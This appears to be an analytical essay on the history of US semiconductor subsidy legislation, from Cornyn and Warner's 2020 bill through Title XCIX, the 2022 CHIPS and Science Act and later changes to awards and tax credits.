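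The car shortage of 2021, which Cornyn also cited often, had a different cause. As he explained to the Senate, carmakers' suppliers expected sales to fall at the start of the pandemic and canceled their chip orders. Chipmakers gave the capacity to other customers, but people kept buying cars. No foreign government cut off chip supplies, and American fabs could also have given the capacity to other customers. The episode does show how expensive a lack of chips can be. Cornyn cited an estimate that it reduced American output by $240 billion in 2021.

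### Warner's case for standards and allies

Warner shared Cornyn's concern about China but came to it through telecommunications. At CSIS in July 2020, he said 5G was perhaps the first new technology since Sputnik in which a rival had both the leading company and control of the rules. Those rules are technical standards, which determine how equipment from different makers works together. A company that shapes them can design its products to fit before its competitors do. Warner said China had "flooded the zones" at the international bodies that write the standards.

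He was also less alarmed than Cornyn about chips, saying China was "still chasing us" in that field. He saw the bill as a chance to act before China caught up, and as a model for policy on 5G, artificial intelligence and quantum computing. He pointed to earlier public spending on the internet and GPS as "quasi industrial policy" that had brought benefits for decades. Those examples support the bill's research programs better than its factory subsidies, because in both cases the government was creating new technology rather than paying companies to move production of existing technology.

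Warner wanted the policy to include allies, and imagined technology alliances built on NATO, Japan and South Korea, or on the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries. He thought German, Indian or Korean companies could receive support if they followed the rules, and that American companies should not take public money and then build their next plant abroad to save "a nickel". He was still unsure whether a subsidized company should keep the resulting inventions to itself or share them with other American firms.

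The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, supported the allied approach. Its *An Allied Approach to Semiconductor Leadership* (2020) argues that developing and making chips has become too expensive and complex for any one nation. Cornyn also wanted to sell American chips to allies, but he cited subsidies in South Korea, Germany and later the European Union as reasons for the United States to spend more. If every ally reasons that way, each may pay companies to build plants that they would otherwise have built in another allied country. The bill's $750 million allied fund, with its rules on disclosing subsidies, was a small attempt to prevent this.

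### Objections to the subsidies

Cornyn himself raised the objection that the government should not pay for a factory if the economics do not work for the company. He answered that China did not follow market rules and that the United States must "either compete or we fall behind". That explains his urgency, but there is a better economic answer. A chip designer that buys everything from Taiwan saves money every year, while the rest of the country would share the damage if a war stopped the supply. The company has little reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits others, so the government may have to. This justifies paying only for the added safety, not for plants that companies would have built anyway.

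On 21 July 2020 Mike Enzi, a Wyoming Republican concerned about the federal debt, warned the Senate against using the pandemic to open "the spending floodgates" for other priorities. Enzi was not talking about chips, but two days later Cornyn said at CSIS that he hoped to pay for the bill through the next pandemic relief package.

*The Wall Street Journal* attacked the House and Senate versions of the funding bill on 3 February 2022, in an editorial titled "The Be More Like China Act". Cornyn read a passage from it to the Senate that day, which noted that the Pentagon already offered incentives for advanced chips and that TSMC was already building in Arizona. He replied that the Pentagon program was a narrow one for weapons and could not supply the wider economy. He said TSMC was building because it expected Congress to pass $52 billion in incentives.

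Cornyn was probably right about the Pentagon program, but his answer on TSMC was only partly right. Although the company wanted federal support, it announced the plant before Congress had considered any such sum. Samsung announced a $17 billion fab in Texas in the fall of 2021, and Intel announced investments in Ohio, both before the money was available. Cornyn treated these plans as a preview of what funding would bring, while a skeptic could say that the companies would have come without it. The announcements do not show which view is correct, because companies that expect a subsidy have good reason to announce early.

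Cornyn did not directly answer the charge in the headline. He later called the subsidies "market-based incentives", a term that overstates how market-based grants are, and wrote in 2026 that Congress had not meant to copy China's command economy. The distinction from China's system has some merit, since companies still chose what to make and put up most of the money. Warner, by contrast, openly used the term "industrial policy".

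*Wechat, Tiktok Bans Averted* (ITIF, 2020) reports that John Neuffer, the head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, said in September 2020 that American companies would not cut off their overseas partners to bring jobs home if the bill passed. Cornyn had told the Senate that the legislation would "eliminate" the vulnerability, but at most it could reduce it.

President Trump, the most powerful critic, asked Congress in March 2025 to get rid of the CHIPS Act. He said the country was giving away "hundreds of billions of dollars" for nothing, though the program's size was about $52 billion. He wanted to use the remaining money to reduce the debt, and implied that tariffs on imported chips would bring companies to the United States. Unlike subsidies, tariffs would bring in money, but they would also raise costs for American companies that use chips and would not help a new American fab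 sell abroad.

Cornyn defended the law by telling *The Hill* that "the whole purpose of this was national security," the San Antonio Current reported. He warned that without chips from Taiwan, the United States would fall into a depression and could not build aircraft like the F-35. In 2022 he had cited a Commerce Department warning of a recession. He explained why the country needed a secure supply of chips, but not why subsidies would secure it better than tariffs. He also did not always put security first. In June 2026, in remarks published by his Senate office, he said the law's investment in Texas was "most important to me".

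### Artificial intelligence in 2026

In 2020 Cornyn mentioned artificial intelligence only in passing, as one of several technologies China was investing in. In June 2026 he told the Senate that the United States needed advanced chips to run data centers and train AI systems, and that AI would shape both weapons and industry. In his July article he called AI a two-country race and wrote that whoever could make powerful chips quickly and at a reasonable price would "dominate the AI playing field". He again used the Strait of Hormuz as a comparison, this time because Iran had recently stopped nearly all oil shipments through it.

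Cornyn's own account does not fit well with the idea that manufacturing decides the AI race. He wrote that the United States was slightly ahead of China in advanced chip design and that Taiwan made 90% of the most advanced chips. If so, American companies had built their AI systems largely with chips from abroad, and access to TSMC's factories had mattered more than owning factories. AI adds to his older argument by making the loss of that access more damaging.

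The article also doesn't clearly distinguish the factories that would help from those that wouldn't. One of Cornyn's main examples was Texas Instruments, which received $1.6 billion, but the company mostly makes older types of chips that manage power and process signals, not the processors that train AI. His point about memory is stronger, because AI systems need large amounts of it, and he wrote that much of the money had gone to fabs that can make it.

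## How the bill became law without its tax credit or money

Sixteen days after Cornyn and Warner introduced their bill, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer announced a rival plan, the American Foundries Act. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton Bill to Support Semiconductor Manufacturing in U.S* (2020) put its cost at $25 billion. The Commerce Department would have given states $15 billion in grants to help build, expand or modernize chip plants. The Defense Department would have received $5 billion for plants, including mainly commercial ones, that could make secure chips for the military and intelligence agencies. The remaining $5 billion was for research, about a third of what Cornyn's bill offered. The plan also barred companies that the Chinese government owned, controlled or influenced, and its summary listed no tax credit.

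Susan Collins, Kirsten Gillibrand, Jim Risch and Marco Rubio supported both Cornyn's bill and Cotton's. The Senate had sent Cornyn's bill to the Finance Committee because of its tax credit, but it sent Cotton's to the Commerce Committee, as LegiScan's *US SB4130* records.

Cotton's group planned from the start to attach its bill to the NDAA. IEEE Spectrum's *U.S. Takes Strategic Step to Onshore Electronics Manufacturing* (January 2021) explains that supporters expected Congress to pass few other laws in an election year. The NDAA had passed 59 years in a row.

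### The Senate amendment

The two groups combined their plans within days. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2244 to Senate Amendment 2301* dates the joint amendment's text to 29 June 2020, three days after Cotton's announcement. Cornyn told the Senate that he and Warner had worked "hand in hand" with Cotton and Schumer on it.

The amendment took the defense partnership from Cotton's bill and the allied fund and technology center from Cornyn's. It also created a grant program for chip plants and ordered a survey of the industry. A summary from Cornyn's office lists these programs but no tax credit and no dollar amounts.

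The Senate adopted the amendment on 21 July by 96 votes to 4. Republicans Mike Lee of Utah, Rand Paul of Kentucky, Richard Shelby of Alabama and Pat Toomey of Pennsylvania voted against it. According to the Congressional Record, none of them explained his vote in that afternoon's debate, though Lee spoke about green cards. Shelby's vote was awkward for the program because he chaired the Appropriations Committee, which would have to help fund it.

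Cotton, one of the amendment's strongest supporters, regretted that the question of funding had been "postponed to another time" and said he looked forward to "having and winning that debate". Reed, another strong supporter, said the amendment did not include funding authorizations and called it "an important first step". Cornyn's original bill had at least set a target for how much later Congresses might spend. The amendment did not, which probably made it easier to support. Mike Enzi, who had warned the Senate about federal debt that same day, voted for it.

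### The House version and the missing tax credit

The House passed its own NDAA the same day, with an amendment from Doris Matsui and Michael McCaul, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Federal Investments in U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing, Research Gain Steam in Congress*. The version that Matsui filed on 17 July, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 116–57* (2020), included about $1.26 billion, all for research in fiscal year 2021: $914 million for the technology center and related programs, $300 million for the National Science Foundation and $50 million for NIST. It specified no sum for the factory grants.

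Her version was stricter than the final law in several ways. No company could receive more than $3 billion in grants, with no exceptions. A company that missed a five-year deadline would have to repay its grant with interest, unless the Commerce Department issued a waiver. The United States could not spend from the allied fund until at least five other governments had joined, and could supply no more than a third of the contributions.

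Neither chamber's amendment contained the tax credit, so the sponsors had dropped it before House and Senate negotiators met to settle a final text. None of them appears to have explained the decision publicly, but the most likely reason is procedural. House rules reserve tax provisions for bills from the Ways and Means Committee, and the Constitution requires revenue bills to begin in the House, so a tax credit in the Senate's defense bill could have put the whole bill at risk. The credit's cost also had no cap, which would have made it hard to add to a defense bill without a budget fight.

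On 8 December 2020 Cornyn, Warner, Schumer and Cotton introduced the combined plan as a separate bill, with "and Foundries" added to the old name. LegiScan's *US SB4982* shows it went to the Commerce Committee and no further. The bill did not need to pass because the negotiators had put a version of the plan in the final NDAA as Title XCIX.

### The veto

President Trump had threatened since the summer to veto the NDAA over a plan to rename military bases that honored Confederate leaders. The Senate had passed its version by 86 to 14 anyway, and Defense Daily noted that both chambers had more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

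Trump vetoed the final act on 23 December. Besides the base names, he objected to its limits on withdrawing troops from abroad and its failure to repeal Section 230, the law that protects internet companies from many lawsuits over what their users post. He did not object to the chip programs. He called the act a gift to China and Russia, although Title XCIX was largely an attempt to compete with China.

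The House voted 322 to 87 on 28 December to override the veto. The Senate voted 80 to 12 to take up the matter and completed the override on 1 January 2021 by 81 to 13.

### What Title XCIX kept and changed

The table compares the June 2020 bill with the law as it appeared in the U.S. Code's *Creating Helpful Incentives to Produce Semiconductors for America* (2021), before Congress amended it in 2022.

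| Provision | June 2020 bill | Title XCIX |
|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | 40%, falling to zero after 2026 | None |
| Factory aid | Grants to states and local governments | Aid directly to companies |
| Money for factory aid | Tariff receipts, up to $10 billion in the fund at a time | No amount |
| Limit on aid | None | $3 billion per project unless the president certifies a need for more |
| Late projects | Full repayment if unfinished after five years | Gradual recovery, with waivers |
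| Restricted research partners | Governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | "Foreign entities of concern" |
| Technology center | $3 billion | Kept, no amount |
| Packaging program | $5 billion, optional | Required once funded, no amount |
| National Science Foundation and Energy Department research | $5 billion | Dropped |
| Allied fund | $750 million, required | Optional, no amount |
| Industry survey | Start within 90 days, no report required | Start within 180 days, report to Congress required |

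Title XCIX paid companies directly, so a company that broke the rules would owe the money back, rather than its state. The company still needed an offer from a state or local government, but the offer could be land, worker training or research funding, and the federal award no longer had to match it dollar for dollar.

Companies also had to meet conditions that were not in the 2020 bill. They had to invest in workers and the surrounding community, secure training commitments from local colleges, and show that they could keep the plant running without more federal aid. In return, they could use the money for some operating costs as well as construction.

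The $3 billion limit was looser than Matsui's. It applied to each project instead of each company, and the president could lift it by certifying that a larger award was necessary for national security and for the supply of American-made chips.

The rules on foreign partners became broader. A "foreign entity of concern" could be a company, a person or a government. The definition covered anything under the control or jurisdiction of the governments listed in another law, which were those of the same four countries named in the 2020 bill. A chipmaker could now lose its whole award over a research deal with a private Chinese company, but only if the Commerce Department had already told it which technologies were off limits and it knowingly broke the rule. Chipmakers could still build ordinary fabs in China.

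The basic research programs fared worst. The National Science Foundation and the Energy Department were to take part in the technology center, but the law dropped the $5 billion for their own chip research. The bill would have given DARPA's Electronics Resurgence Initiative $2 billion. The law mentions the initiative mainly to say that officials choosing companies for the new defense partnership could consider whether they had taken part in it.

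The Treasury no longer had to create the allied fund, but it had to explain to Congress every year why it had not. Any country that joined would need limits on chip technology exports to China similar to those of the United States. The original bill's rules for the fund had not mentioned China.

### "Subject to the availability of appropriations"

Under Title XCIX, the Commerce Department "shall" establish the factory program, the technology center and the packaging program, but each duty is "subject to the availability of appropriations". The duties therefore depended on funding, so even a company that met every condition had no right to payment.

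Other parts of the law did not depend on funding. Officials had to begin the industry survey within 180 days, and the president had to set up the White House subcommittee on chip research. So for its first 19 months, Title XCIX mostly led to studies and preparations.

The Semiconductor Industry Association had already estimated that companies would build 9 new American fabs in ten years with no federal program, 14 with a $20 billion program and 19 with a $50 billion one, IEEE Spectrum reported. By that estimate, nearly half the fabs built under the $50 billion program would have been built without it, and each extra fab would have cost taxpayers $5 billion.

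### The fight over money

The Senate agreed to the larger figure on 8 June 2021, when it passed the U.S. Innovation and Competition Act, a wide-ranging bill on competition with China, by 68 to 32. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill provided $50.2 billion over five years for programs in Title XCIX. Factories would receive $39 billion of that, including $19 billion in the first year, and the other $11.2 billion would go to research and packaging. The bill added $2 billion for a defense fund and $500 million for work with allies, for a total of $52.7 billion. It provided almost four times the $10 billion in factory aid in Cornyn's bill, but less money for research.

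By then the main dispute was about construction wages. A Senate committee had added a rule based on the Davis-Bacon Act, a 1931 law that requires builders on federal projects to pay at least the usual local wage for each trade. The rule would cover private fabs that received chip money. Cornyn said the rule set a troubling precedent and endangered support for the bill. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record, he also argued that it would bring workers "zero benefit" because chipmaking already paid well.

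That last argument did not apply, because the rule protected the people who built a fab, not those who later worked in it. Cornyn and Cotton proposed an amendment to remove the rule, which failed 42 to 58 (Congressional Record, 2021). Cornyn still voted for the bill, but Cotton voted against it.

The House did not pass its own version until February 2022, and the two chambers then disagreed for months about trade and other matters outside the chip programs. In July they gave up on a full compromise and passed a narrower bill, the CHIPS and Science Act. The Senate vote was 64 to 33, according to a scorecard by CWA, a communications workers' union. President Biden signed the bill on 9 August 2022.

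Support had fallen far below 96 votes, partly because the new law cost money and partly because it contained much more than the chip programs. Cotton, who had looked forward to winning the funding debate, voted no again. So did Marsha Blackburn, Jim Risch and Marco Rubio, three original Republican cosponsors of Cornyn's bill.

The act kept the $52.7 billion total, the $39 billion for factories, and the wage rule. It moved $200 million of the remaining money into worker training. It also closed a gap in Title XCIX by generally barring recipients of factory money from expanding advanced chipmaking in China for ten years.

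Congress also brought back the tax credit, at a rate of 25%, in the 2022 act. Ron Wyden and Mike Crapo, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Finance Committee, had introduced a separate bill for a 25% credit in June 2021 with Cornyn, Warner and two other senators. The tax committee leaders' role in its return is consistent with the procedural explanation for the credit's absence in 2020, but does not prove it.

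The new credit was initially less generous than Cornyn's but easier to use. The rate of Cornyn's credit depended on when a company built and equipped its plant, and would have fallen each year after 2024. The 2022 credit stayed at 25% for any qualifying plant whose construction began by the end of 2026, even if the plant opened years later. Companies could also receive the 2022 credit as cash.

### The programs since 2022

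By the time Biden left office in January 2025, the Commerce Department had signed final factory awards worth more than $30 billion. The largest went to Intel ($7.9 billion), TSMC ($6.6 billion), Micron ($6.2 billion) and Samsung ($4.7 billion). Matsui's limit of $3 billion per company would have ruled out all four. The companies were to receive the money in stages as they met construction and production targets.

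The Trump administration used the slow payments to renegotiate. In August 2025 Intel agreed to give the federal government about 10% of its shares in return for $8.9 billion. Of this, $5.7 billion was grant money that Intel had won but not yet received, and $3.2 billion came from a program to make secure chips for the military. The government also gave up its right to reclaim the $2.2 billion it had already paid Intel. Title XCIX lets the Commerce Department choose the "funding type" of each award, which is broader than the grants in Cornyn's bill, but it does not mention buying shares, so it is debatable whether it allows such a deal.

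The Biden administration chose a new nonprofit, Natcast, to run the technology center and planned research sites in New York, California and Arizona. In August 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took back $7.4 billion that the department had committed to Natcast, saying the Biden administration had set up the nonprofit illegally. The department then began to steer research money toward individual companies. In December 2025 it agreed in principle to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a startup developing lasers for chipmaking machines, in exchange for shares.

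In July 2025 Trump signed a tax law that raised the tax credit, which Congress had left out in 2020, from 25% to 35% for plants and equipment that enter service after 2025. A company could claim $3.5 billion on $10 billion of eligible plant and equipment entering service in 2026, compared with $2 billion under Cornyn's original schedule. The law kept the 31 December 2026 deadline for starting construction.
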